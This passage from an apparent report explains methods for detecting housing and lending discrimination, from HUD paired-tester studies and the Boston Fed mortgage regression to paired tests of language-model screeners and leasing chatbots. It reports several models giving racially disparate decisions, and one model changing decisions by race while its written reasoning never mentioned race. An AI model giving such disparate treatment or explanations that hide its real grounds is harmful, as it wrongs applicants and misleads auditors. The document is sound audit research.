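The 2012 study's null result for Hispanic homebuyers held across many kinds of treatment and across the metropolitan areas. In 1989 agents had shown more homes to the white tester than to the Hispanic tester by a net margin of 13 percent, but by 2000 that gap had disappeared. The 2012 study could still have missed a small gap. It ran roughly 1,070 sales tests for each minority group, and one tester saw more homes than the other in about two-thirds of visits. With that sample size and that much variation, chance can move the net measure by about four points in either direction. The study measured a gap of 2 points, so a true gap of 5 would not be surprising.

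### Why the four studies are hard to compare

Turner and colleagues warn that the results of the four studies cannot be compared precisely. Researchers changed the test each time, usually for good reasons.

In the 1977 study, testers asked about a type of home instead of a particular advertised one. The Black tester always went first in rental tests, and the white tester always went first in sales tests. If someone else rented an apartment between the two visits, only the white tester would miss it, which would have made discrimination against Black renters look smaller than it was. A home sold between visits would have made discrimination against Black buyers look larger than it was. The later studies chose the order at random.

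The studies also found homes in different ways. The 1977 study used one sample of newspaper advertisements per city. The 1989 study used a new sample every week, and the 2000 study added other publications. By 2012 newspapers had lost most of their housing advertisements, so that year's study used only websites such as Craigslist and Zillow. Some of the difference between the 2000 and 2012 results may therefore reflect differences between landlords who advertised in newspapers and those who advertised online.

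The first three studies also compared only what happened in person, since an agent might not know a caller's race. Critics replied that agents could guess race from a caller's voice and screen people out by telephone, which would leave the most discriminatory agents out of the results. The 2012 study was the first to record the telephone stage, and it found no significant gap for renters and a gap of 2.4 points for Black homebuyers.

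HUD accepted the loss of comparability in the 2012 study, stating that capturing current market practices mattered more than measuring change precisely. The 2000 study had the opposite priority and copied much of the 1989 method, so the comparison between those two years is the most reliable in the series. Most of the changes between 2000 and 2012 were too small to distinguish from chance, even before accounting for the new method.

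Any company that tests its leasing agents or screening software for years will also have to decide whether to update the test. An unchanged test will gradually stop resembling what applicants do, but after an update, a change in the results could come from the agents, the software or the new procedure. Running the old and new versions side by side for one round would show how much the procedure contributes, though the company would have to pay for two tests.

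### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

The most serious dispute about the method began in the 1993 book on testing. Two contributors, James Heckman and Peter Siegelman, argued that two people are never fully matched. Researchers can give testers the same income, job and family, but the testers still differ in manner, accent and many other ways that an agent can notice but researchers have not measured. Matching can even make this worse, because when testers are identical on everything important, a trivial difference may decide between them. Heckman and Siegelman also objected that trainers in some hiring studies had told testers how pervasive discrimination was, which could have led testers to act in ways that produced the expected result.

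The hiring tests they examined give some support to this. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) reproduces the results for each pair of testers in three cities. In one Denver pair, which applied for 18 jobs, the white tester got five that the Black tester did not. In another, which applied for 53 jobs, the Black tester got ten that the white tester did not. Neither pair had any results in the opposite direction. Such large differences between pairs suggest that the particular testers mattered a lot.

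The same table also contains evidence against them. All five pairs in Washington favored the white tester, and in total the white tester alone got the job 46 times and the Black tester alone 14 times. For quirks of individual testers to produce that result, they would have to favor the white tester in every pair. Heckman stresses that employers treated the two testers alike in 75 to 87 percent of applications, depending on the city, and sees only a slight preference for white applicants overall. But in most of those applications neither tester got the job, which gives little evidence of whom the employer would have preferred.

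Yinger, who also wrote for the 1993 book, argued that unmatched traits were unlikely to bias housing tests much, because renting or buying a home is a simpler transaction than hiring. Agents ask customers about few traits, so two testers who give the same answers are nearly identical for the agent's purposes. The 2000 study recorded some testers' real incomes and education, which allowed a partial check of this argument. Adjusting for these traits made little difference to the results, although Oh and Yinger concede that others could still matter.

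Heckman and Siegelman raised another objection, which better matching cannot answer. Suppose a landlord accepts anyone whose overall reliability reaches a certain bar, but only part of that reliability appears on the application. Suppose also that the hidden part is the same on average for Black and white applicants but varies more among Black applicants. Heckman's illustration uses a standard deviation of 1.5 for Black applicants and 1 for white applicants. The test results then depend on how strong the researchers made the testers' applications, even though the landlord holds everyone to the same bar.

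| Strength of both testers' applications | White testers accepted | Black testers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One point below the bar | 16% | 25% |
| At the bar | 50% | 50% |
| One point above the bar | 84% | 75% |

Paired tests can mislead when one racial group varies more than the other in characteristics that the test doesn't match. Weak applicants succeed only if they are unusually good on these characteristics, while strong applicants fail only if they are unusually bad on them, and both extremes are more common in the group that varies more. The same landlord can therefore appear to favor Black testers in one study and white testers in another, depending on whether the testers pose as weak or strong applicants. The difference in variation can also hide real discrimination by offsetting its effect.

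Written tests also have this problem. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, notes that identical applications remove differences in what an employer sees, but the employer may still believe that unseen qualities vary more in one group. He proposes varying the applicants' qualifications within the study, because a better qualification changes the outcome less when the unseen qualities vary a lot. If a good credit rating raises replies to white senders more than replies to Black senders, the researcher can use the difference to measure how much more uncertain landlords are about the Black senders, and remove that effect from the estimate of discrimination. This works only if landlords give the credit rating itself the same weight for both groups, which would not be true of a landlord who disbelieves good credit ratings for Black applicants.

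Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to the ten studies that had suitable data. Just over half of the estimates from hiring studies fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. The four housing studies, two from Sweden, one from Spain and one from the United States, had each found that landlords were 9 to 17 percentage points less likely to respond positively to minority renters, and these results held up after the correction. All four were written tests, so they don't directly measure discrimination during in-person visits.

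There is also an indirect reason to doubt that unequal variation explains the national housing results. HUD's testers were always well qualified, as in the bottom row of the table. If greater variation among Black applicants were producing the gap, the gap should shrink for less qualified testers. Turner and colleagues cite research suggesting that marginally qualified homeseekers instead face more discrimination, though that research concerns mortgage lending.

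Neumark and Rich regard the effect of unequal variation as an artifact of the study design, and they know of no legal writing that treats it as discrimination. Their view is arguable, since a landlord who knows nothing about two applicants except their names, and is warier of one because Black applicants seem less predictable, has still used race to decide.

### What human testers cannot reach

All the testers in the national studies were clearly able to afford the home, and in most metropolitan areas they claimed higher incomes than the average minority household has. For a company with a screening model, this leaves out the most important cases, which are applicants near the cut-off. A change in the model or the cut-off mostly affects them, because an applicant far above the cut-off gets the apartment under almost any version of the model.

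Testers have to stop before the application. They also cannot measure how a landlord treats current tenants, because the landlord knows who the tenants are.

The national studies sample only advertised homes. To test one consequence of this, Pitingolo and Ross gave more weight to tests in parts of each metropolitan area where more homes had recently changed hands, and the estimates barely changed. But reweighting cannot add landlords who never advertise widely. The 2000 study tried to reach some of them through community newspapers, fliers and foreign-language papers. Turner and James report no evidence that discrimination varied with the source of the advertisement. Pitingolo and Ross agree about rentals but report substantially worse treatment of Black homebuyers for homes found through these alternative sources.

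Some providers have also changed their behavior in response to testing. *Changing Contexts and New Directions for the Use of Testing* (Freiberg and Squires, 2015) describes landlords who keep homes out of public view, and agents who treat everyone much the same at first contact but differently later. It draws on investigations by the Fair Housing Justice Center, a New York group that Freiberg represents, and deliberately leaves out details of how testers catch such practices. Because the investigations covered particular landlords, they cannot show how common the behavior is. Even so, a shrinking gap in a standard test could reflect better concealment as well as fairer treatment.

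Freiberg and Squires doubt that another national study of the old kind would measure discrimination reliably. They would instead fund targeted tests that use repeated contacts and vary their methods from site to site. Landlords have a harder time anticipating such tests, but the results are harder to compare from year to year.

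## Paired tests run on AI models

Human testers have to stop before submitting an application, but a company that owns a screening model can run invented applications through it in a test environment, where nobody relies on the answer, and see the final decision. It can submit the same application a hundred times, which would make a leasing agent suspicious, and test thousands of pairs on every new version. This costs little. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) sent 9,945 requests to language models, the systems behind chatbots, for $57 in fees.

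Outsiders rarely have the access they need to run paired tests on scoring models. The vendor holds the model and the landlord sets the cut-off, so a fair housing group needs both to cooperate. Leasing chatbots are an exception because anyone can write to them.

### How to run the test

The property company could test its screening model in six steps:

1. The company records exactly what it is testing: the model version, any written instructions, the cut-off, and the rules that staff or software apply afterwards. Every test case goes through the whole chain.
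2. It draws profiles from recent applicants, removes anything that identifies them, and adds extra profiles from near the cut-off, where a small change can flip the decision.
3. It makes two versions of each profile that differ only in one signal of group membership, such as the name, the postcode, a housing voucher or the language of the inquiry.
4. It runs both versions, and repeats each call if the output varies at random.
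5. It counts the pairs in which only one version succeeded, separately for each direction.
6. It reruns the test after every change to the model, the instructions or the cut-off, and on a regular schedule in between.

Test profiles based on real applicants are better than invented ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses details from 1,000 mortgage applications made in 2022. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) instead builds 1,500 pairs with random incomes between $40,000 and $150,000 and random loans between $200,000 and $1 million. Random profiles cover unusual applicants, but they can also pair the lowest income with the largest loan, and a lender learns little about its customers from that combination.

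Each signal needs its own precautions. A single name can carry associations of its own, so Lo rotated names at random from published lists. Bowen and colleagues used only names that more than 80 percent of survey respondents perceived as Black or as white. A translated inquiry has to state the same facts in both languages. A voucher affects how the renter will pay, so a chatbot that suggests different apartments to a voucher holder may be helping. Lo decided in advance to count such a change as harmful only if the suggestions moved away from the best apartments that met the renter's requirements.

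Suppose the company runs 2,000 pairs that differ only in whether the name sounds white or Black.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The model approved both versions | 1,180 |
| The model refused both versions | 700 |
| The model approved only the version with the white-sounding name | 74 |
| The model approved only the version with the Black-sounding name | 46 |

The gross measure is 3.7 percent and the net measure is 1.4 percent. If the kind of name made no difference, each of the 120 disagreeing pairs would be equally likely to favor either name, like a coin toss. In 120 tosses, heads comes up 60 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. The 74 pairs that favor the white-sounding name are 2.6 standard deviations above that average. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in a hundred. This is McNemar's test.

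In tests of people, chance inflates the gross measure. A model that always gives the same output for the same input has no such randomness, so all 120 disagreements come from the change of name. They may not reflect race, however, because some models react to any change of wording, and replacing one white-sounding name with another might also flip decisions. The company can check by running that comparison too. If it flips 110 decisions, the model is erratic near its cut-off, and the gross measure is little evidence of an effect of race. HUD's researchers needed their three-tester experiment to learn the same thing about people.

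Most language models produce partly random output. Suppose a model approves a file 55 percent of the time under a white-sounding name and 50 percent of the time under a Black-sounding one. With one call per version, the two decisions will differ half the time, and the gross measure for such files will be 27.5 percent, although the real difference is 5 points. Repeating each call twenty times gives a rough approval rate for that file under each name. The company should then compare the two rates file by file, because twenty calls about one applicant provide no information about the next.

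Paired tests can also compare how often a model fails to answer. When Bowen and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus that an applicant was Black, the model gave a usable answer 74 percent of the time after up to ten attempts, compared with almost every time for white applicants. A lender that analyzed only the answers would drop about a quarter of the Black applications from its test, and in live use those applicants might wait longer for a decision.

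### Fixed and refreshed test panels

A test panel is a stored set of paired test cases that the company runs repeatedly. If the panel never changes, a change in the result can come only from the model or the software around it. Gao and colleagues' hiring experiment used a fixed panel, which gave every model the same profiles and job postings. A refreshed panel uses profiles from the latest applicants, so it shows how the model treats people applying now.

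The two can give opposite impressions. Suppose a model treats both versions of a strong file alike but favors the white-sounding name by a net 6 percent among weak files. Weak files make up 30 percent of applications at launch and 60 percent two years later. The vendor then updates the model, which halves the disparity among weak files.

| | Net measure, weak files only | Fixed panel | Refreshed panel |
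|---|---|---|---|
| Launch (30% weak files) | 6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Two years later (60% weak files) | 6% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| After the update (60% weak files) | 3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

If the company used only the fixed panel, it would miss that the disparity facing its applicants had doubled. The refreshed panel alone would show the same 1.8 percent after the update as at launch, so the company might conclude that the vendor's work had no effect.

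Real models treat some applicants more unequally than others. In Bowen and colleagues' main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants with average credit scores 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants. The gap was 13.3 percentage points when scores were one standard deviation, or 61 points, lower. If the typical score among a lender's applicants fell by that much, the gap would grow by more than half without any change to the model.

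Fixed panels also go out of date. If rents rise by a fifth and the panel's incomes don't, the model may refuse nearly every profile, and a pair cannot reveal a disparity when both versions are refused. Replacing the panel creates a break in the record, but the company can correct for this with little effort by running the old and new panels on the same version of the model. It should also withhold some cases from the vendor, who could otherwise adjust the model until it passes them.

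### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Bowen and colleagues ran their main experiment in April 2024. They gave each of the 1,000 applications three different credit scores and submitted each version twice, once labeled as coming from a Black applicant and once from a white applicant, for a total of 6,000 requests. For each request, GPT-4 Turbo recommended whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. Besides the 8.5-point gap in approvals, it recommended rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Labeling an applicant as Black lowered the chance of approval about as much as a 120-point drop in a white applicant's credit score.

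That experiment stated the applicant's race, which no lender would do. When the researchers used names instead, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest-rate gap to 0.10. When they compared the cities with the largest and smallest shares of Black residents in each state, the approval gap was 0.3 points and not statistically significant, though interest rates still differed by 0.06 points.

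The same requests to eight models gave very different results. These are four of them, from consecutive versions of two OpenAI product lines:

| Model | Approval gap against Black applicants | Interest-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 31.9 points | 0.47 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 8.3 points | 0.37 points |
| GPT-4 (2023) | none | 0.09 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |

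Switching from one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to the next would have cut a lender's racial approval gap by three-quarters, while switching from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo would have introduced a gap. Meta's smaller Llama 3 model approved every application but still recommended slightly higher rates for Black applicants. A company that tests only yes-or-no decisions can miss disparities in scores or prices.

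These models are now outdated, and the researchers did not expect lenders to use general-purpose models as underwriters. One of their more encouraging findings was that telling GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap by about 60 percent. Later results with such instructions have been mixed. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tried three of them on four small models that anyone can download, and none narrowed the gap in all four.

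Their design also changed the neighborhood's figures, which a name test holds fixed. They took 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied in 2023, all from neighborhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations, and made a second version of each with the figures of a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area and with a similar income level. Only the neighborhood's minority share and its income relative to the area changed. Llama-3.1-8B refused the original version more often for every group in all five states. The largest gap was in New York, where it refused 54.7 percent of applications from Hispanic neighborhoods and 34.0 percent of the same applications with a mostly white neighborhood's figures.

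The gap for that model averaged 12.0 points. It fell to 5.6 when the researchers told the model to ignore the neighborhood, and rose to 14.1 when they told it to act as a fair lending examiner. Another model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions almost equally often but gave different reasons. Among New York pairs in which it refused both versions, it cited "Other," which gives an applicant nothing to act on, for 51.3 percent of the applications from Hispanic neighborhoods and 7.7 percent of their counterparts. A finance-specialized model cited credit history more often for some minority neighborhoods, although the files contained no credit information.

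The size of these gaps is a poor guide to the gaps a lender would see. The files stated the minority share, which a careful lender would leave out, and lacked credit scores, so the models had little other information to use. The researchers also used a prompt format that the models' developers had not trained them on. The experiment is more useful as evidence that disparities can show up in the reasons for a refusal, which a monitor can record without extra work.

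### Tests that resemble actual use

A model can pass a simple test but fail when the same question includes the context it would have in real use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in signals of race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With the simplest prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

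The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for identical white candidates. Asking the models to reason step by step removed the gap, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that rule, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. Across all the settings, gaps reached 12 points, and every gap favored Black or female candidates.

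The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description had caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they removed the phrases. The size of a gap matters more for monitoring than its direction, since the law also forbids treating white applicants worse because of their race. A company that counted only the pairs in which the minority applicant lost would have found nothing wrong.

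Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the difference either. Paired tests showed that Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either trait.

A landlord's system is likely to have context of this kind. Its instructions might describe the building's community, and when demand is strong, the landlord might add a line telling the model to accept only the best applications. A panel of application forms alone would not test the effect of that line, so the property company should store the full instructions with each test and rerun the panel whenever someone edits them.

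### Chatbots that recommend neighborhoods and apartments

The national studies found that real estate agents steered Black and white buyers to different neighborhoods. Chatbots can do the same when someone asks where to live. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The study, from the National Fair Housing Alliance's research lab, extends a 2024 audit by Liu, So and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 steered Black and white homeseekers toward areas where their own group was the majority.

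Samad and colleagues told each model that a home buyer was Black, Hispanic or white, or gave no race, and asked for five ZIP codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. They repeated every combination 20 times. They checked whether a model recommended a ZIP code more often to buyers of a given race when more people of that race lived there.

When the prompt mentioned only race, usually just one of the seven models steered Black buyers in Chicago, Houston and New York, and more did so in Los Angeles. More models typically steered when the prompt included a buyer's preferences. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent Black buyers who described a family's needs to majority-Black areas on the South Side. Most of the recommendations for other buyers with the same needs were on the North Side, where measures such as income and employment were generally better. Requests based on budget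 and commute produced little steering except in Houston, where the direction of steering for Black buyers also sometimes reversed. A company that tested its chatbot in only one city, or only with requests that left out preferences, could easily reach the wrong conclusion about other cities or requests.

Lo, by contrast, found no significant difference in 47 of 48 planned comparisons. Lo wrote 150 requests from imaginary New York renters, each with a budget, a number of bedrooms and a maximum commute, and gave the models 120 real listings to choose from for each request. The requests came in four versions: unsigned, signed with a white-sounding name, signed with a Black-sounding name, and signed with a neutral name and mentioning a housing voucher. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, all much newer than those in Samad and colleagues' study.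 In the one comparison with a significant difference, Claude Opus 5 recommended apartments about $28 a month cheaper to voucher holders, which probably helped them.

The newer models may not explain the better results, because the studies also differ in two other ways. Lo signaled race through names instead of stating it, as Samad and colleagues did, and had models pick from a list instead of letting them name any ZIP code in the city. Lo did not run an open-ended version and warns against concluding that these models never steer. A company should test the task its product gives the model.

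Lo also adopted a rule of reporting no systematic bias whenever random variation exceeded the differences between versions of a request. When Lo sent GPT-5.6 Luna the same request again, the rent of its recommendations, relative to the suitable listings that best fit the renter's stated priority, varied with a standard deviation of about $190 a month. The four versions of the request differed by only about $13. The rule suits a cautious researcher better than a monitor, because random variation averages out over thousands of renters and a consistent $13 penalty would not. The better evidence for Lo's conclusion is that the names' effects were small and compatible with zero. Recommendations were about $5 a month more expensive for renters with white-sounding names than for unsigned requests, and about $8 more expensive for renters with Black-sounding names.

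Missing answers weaken that evidence a little. GPT-5.6 Luna gave unusable responses to 4.7 percent of unsigned requests and 2.4 percent of those with Black-sounding names. Lo recalculated the comparisons using the most extreme values the missing answers could have had. In the worst case, the effect of a Black-sounding name on rent could be anywhere from $120 less to $140 more a month. Such extreme values are very unlikely, but a company that wants to rule out a $50 penalty would need fewer missing answers.

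### The leasing assistant that turned away vouchers

The best-known fair housing case about a chatbot began when Elizabeth Richardson asked about an apartment in Wheeling, a Chicago suburb, on the website of Harbor Group, a national property company. Richardson is Black and uses a federal housing voucher. The automated leasing assistant told her that the company would not accept the voucher. She complained to Open Communities, a local fair housing group. In September 2023, after an investigation of more than six months, Open Communities and Richardson sued Harbor Group and PERQ, which supplied the assistant.

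According to Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023), the assistant detected voucher holders and sent them a preprogrammed refusal. Federal fair housing law does not protect voucher holders as such, so the group argued that the refusals had a discriminatory effect on Black renters, who make up 78 percent of voucher holders in Illinois and 85 percent in the Chicago area.

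A paired test that changed only the name would have missed this policy, because a white voucher holder would have received the same refusal. A test that changed only whether the renter had a voucher would have revealed it with one pair of messages per building. The group still needed data on the race of voucher holders to connect the policy to race. Open Communities (2024) reported that its investigation covered refusals at more than 100 of the company's properties.

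The parties settled in January 2024, and the defendants admitted no wrongdoing. Harbor Group agreed not to refuse applicants solely because of their source of income and accepted two years of monitoring. According to Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement*, Harbor Group had to report voucher applications and denials in eight states, and PERQ agreed not to supply any client with an assistant that automatically denies housing to voucher holders in violation of the Fair Housing Act. Open Communities would help write the new replies.

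The reporting requirement misses renters who give up after the assistant's first reply, because they never apply and so appear in neither the applications nor the denials. Sending each building's assistant a pair of inquiries every month, one mentioning a voucher, would cover those first replies and take very little work.

The case reached court because the assistant gave its reason in writing, so Richardson knew why she had been turned away. An applicant turned away with a low screening score does not know why.

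### Whether editing a name changes race

Some scholars doubt that a paired test can isolate race. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) criticizes the idea that race works like a drug that an experimenter can give to one of two identical people. She argues that race is a social category, made up of the ways institutions and other people treat those they place in it. A person of another race therefore can't be the same in every other respect, and an experimenter who keeps everything else fixed removes much of what makes up the category. On her account, deciding whether a practice discriminates requires a view of what the category is and how it is fair to treat people in it, which no experiment can supply.

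She and the philosopher Lily Hu made a related argument about machine learning in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Researchers often draw diagrams in which sex causes other features, such as a person's field of study, and then ask what a model would do if sex changed and some of those features stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that some of these features are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a given society, so a researcher cannot separate them from sex and hold them constant.

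One response is to make a narrower claim. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the effect of a decision-maker's perception of race instead of race itself. A landlord perceives something from the name when opening an email, and an experimenter can change that name. The same reasoning applies to a model, because the company can change one field and compare the outputs. The company can show that a decision depended on a name without a theory of race, and a name has no bearing on whether someone will pay the rent.

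A name can convey more than race. Lo acknowledges that the Black-sounding and white-sounding names in the study also suggest different social classes, and Bowen and colleagues concede that lenders could associate names and cities with risk for reasons other than race. Using several signals helps. If names, a stated race and membership of a Black professional association all shift decisions the same way, class is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

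Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, which they cannot do with a landlord. Karvonen and Marks found that models favored candidates who listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. They had used a separate set of invented cases to find the pattern of activity in each model that distinguishes Black from white people. When they set that pattern to a neutral value for every candidate, most of the advantage disappeared. This suggests the models responded to the colleges through the same internal pattern as to race, though a pattern derived partly from names could also reflect class.

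The objection matters most when the results are reassuring. If a name test finds no disagreeing pairs, the company knows that its model ignores names, but the model's results may still differ greatly between the groups those names stand for.

### Why a name test misses the postcode model

The retrained tenant model described earlier, which uses postcode, is an extreme example. It does not use the name, so in a test of 2,000 pairs that differ only in the name, both applications in every pair get the same decision. Yet the model approves 65 percent of Group A and 40 percent of Group B.

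A paired test that changes the postcode can reveal part of the problem. In the postcodes where half of Group B lives, the model's approval rates are 20 points lower for strong and weak files alike. If the company takes applicants from those postcodes and gives the second version of each file an address in another part of the city, the model approves 20 more of every 100 files. Averaged over all of Group B, that is 10 points, the same 10 attributed to different treatment of similar files in the earlier calculation.

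This test works only if the tester changes the right field. Bowen and colleagues changed the city and found almost no effect on approvals, but a city is a weak signal of race. In twelve states, the cities they compared differed by less than five percentage points in their share of Black residents. Agarwal and colleagues found large effects when they changed the neighborhood's minority share. A model can also combine several fields that each predict race only weakly, and changing any one of them would then reveal little.

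Changing several fields at once catches more, but it makes it harder to say what the two versions still have in common. The other 15 points of the gap come from Group B having more weak files, and a paired test misses them because both versions of a file are equally weak. If the company also changed the file to make it typical of Group A, the test would recover the full 25 points, but it would no longer compare equally qualified applicants. A paired test can't determine whether those 15 points are lawful, because that depends on the justification for refusing weak files.

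## Regression analysis of mortgage records

Regression analysis uses decisions about real applicants, rather than the invented applications used in paired tests. Because real applicants differ in many ways at once, the regression estimates how much of the gap in decisions between two groups remains among applicants with similar files. Researchers have developed the method furthest in mortgage lending, because HMDA requires lenders to report their decisions.

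### What lenders report

In 1975 the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act only required lenders to report how many mortgages they made and where. Amendments in 1989 added the race, sex and income of each applicant and whether the lender approved the application. Since 2018 lenders have also reported the applicant's credit score and debt-to-income ratio and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. If they used automated underwriting software, which recommends whether to approve a loan, they report its name and its recommendation. Lenders that made fewer than 500 ordinary mortgages in each of the previous two years don't have to report these newer items (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*).

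The public version of the data leaves out credit scores and the software's recommendations. Regulators and some government economists can use a confidential version that includes them, but it still lacks the applicant's cash reserves and time in the current job.

The records are also published late. The 1990 data, the first to cover individual applicants, came out in October 1991. Publication is somewhat faster now. HousingWire's *Analysis shows proprietary reverse mortgages grew 118% in 2025* (2026) reported on a trade association's analysis of the 2025 records in July 2026. Still, if a lender's model began to disadvantage a group in January 2025, outsiders could not have seen it in these records for more than a year.

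### Reading the group coefficient

The analyst models the probability of denial using the factors that lenders consider, such as credit score, debt and loan size, and adds group membership. Since the outcome is yes or no, the usual choice is a logistic regression:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + cG

Here *p* is the probability that the lender refuses the applicant, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of refusal. Each *x* is a factor such as the credit score, and its *b* measures how strongly that factor moves the odds. *G* is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else. A computer finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the actual decisions. If *c* is zero, two applicants with the same *x* values have the same odds of refusal regardless of group. A positive *c* means that members of the protected group have higher odds of refusal than other applicants with the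 same *x* values.

The coefficient *c* measures a difference in the logarithm of the odds of refusal, not in percentage points. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992), the best-known study of this kind, estimated *c* at 0.68 for Black and Hispanic applicants, which multiplies the odds of refusal by e^0.68, or 1.97. A white applicant with a 10 percent chance of refusal has odds of 0.111. A minority applicant with the same file has odds of 0.219, which is a chance of 0.219/1.219, or 18 percent. The same coefficient adds fewer percentage points for applicants whom lenders almost always accept or almost always refuse.

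| Chance of refusal, white applicant | Chance of refusal, minority applicant with the same file | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 1.9 points |
| 10% | 18.0% | 8.0 points |
| 50% | 66.4% | 16.4 points |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points |

Munnell and colleagues estimated each white applicant's chance of refusal, then recalculated it as if the applicant belonged to a minority. The average chance rose by 56 percent. Lenders in Boston refused 11 percent of white applicants, so minority applicants with the same files would have faced a refusal rate of about 17 percent.

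The coefficients of a linear regression are already in percentage points, so they need no conversion. But the model can predict probabilities below 0 or above 100 percent for unusual files.

### The Boston study

The 1990 data showed that lenders across the country refused Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. Lenders replied that the data omitted credit histories, debts and down payments, which they said explained the difference. Munnell and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, set out to collect the missing information.

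Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked 131 lenders in the Boston area, each with at least 25 mortgage applications, to provide 38 more facts about each applicant. The request covered all of these lenders' Black and Hispanic applicants, more than 1,100 people, and a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. After removing refinancings, withdrawn applications and incomplete files, the researchers had 3,062 applications, 722 of them from minority applicants.

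Lenders refused 28.1 percent of the minority applicants and 10.3 percent of the white applicants, a gap of 17.8 points. Differences between the two groups explain part of the gap. On average, minority applicants had weaker credit histories, less wealth and smaller down payments, and they more often wanted to buy buildings with two to four apartments, which lenders consider riskier. The researchers fitted a regression to the white applicants alone and used it to predict how lenders would have treated the minority applicants if they had been white. The predicted refusal rate was 20.2 percent, which leaves 7.9 points of the gap unexplained.

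This gap is larger than the 6-point gap above because it is calculated for people with minority applicants' files. More of those files were borderline, and a group coefficient raises the refusal probability most for borderline files. The version published in 1996 used this comparison. Boston Fed (2020), the bank's own summary, reports that version's gap as falling from 18 points to just over 8, with refusal rates of 28 and 20 percent.

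Lenders approved 97 percent of minority applicants with unblemished files, but fewer than one applicant in five, white or minority, had such a file. The rest had at least one flaw that a loan officer could overlook, and Munnell and colleagues concluded that lenders overlooked flaws more readily for white applicants. This makes discrimination hard to find by reading files one at a time, because nearly every refused applicant has a flaw that would justify the refusal. Refused minority applicants in this sample also had weaker files on average than refused white applicants, so someone comparing only the refusals could have thought lenders were lenient with minorities.

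### The dispute over the data

The study led regulators to change how they examined lenders, and it drew many critics. Browne and Tootell, who co-wrote it, responded to them in 1995.

Some critics said the data contained errors. Liebowitz counted some unusual but possible files as errors, such as those of approved applicants with more debts than assets. Horne, who had seen bank examiners' notes on some of the loan files, said the notes revealed many mistakes. According to Browne and Tootell, most of Horne's corrections were small, such as a few dollars of income or an applicant's sex. He also recoded some refusals as approvals, including cases in which a mortgage insurer had turned the applicant down. The race coefficient stayed large and statistically significant even with his version of the data.

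Browne and Tootell also argued that random errors in the applicants' characteristics would not normally bias the race coefficient, but this understates the risk. If credit histories contain errors, the regression adjusts for credit history only partly, and some of the real credit difference between the groups ends up in the race coefficient. The stronger evidence against such bias is that correcting the errors barely changed the results.

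Glennon and Stengel (1994), economists at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reached a similar conclusion after reanalyzing the data in *An Evaluation of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's Study*. They agreed that the data contained many errors, but found that correcting the obvious ones had little effect. Changing the form of the regression had a larger effect. The Boston model assumed that each increase in the size of the loan relative to the home's value had the same effect on the log odds, but lenders pay most attention above 80 percent, where they usually require mortgage insurance. Glennon and Stengel allowed for such thresholds and added facts such as years of education. On the same 1,367 applications, the race coefficient fell from 0.98 to 0.71. More than a quarter of the original estimate therefore came from describing the lenders' rules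 too crudely, but the remaining coefficient was still highly significant.

They also applied the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to the average applicant of each group and attributed 44 percent of the gap to differences in treatment. They thought this was lower than the Boston study's figure, which they gave as 56 percent, but they seem to have mistaken the explained share of the Boston gap for the unexplained share. Munnell and colleagues could not explain 7.9 points of the 17.8-point gap, which is also 44 percent.

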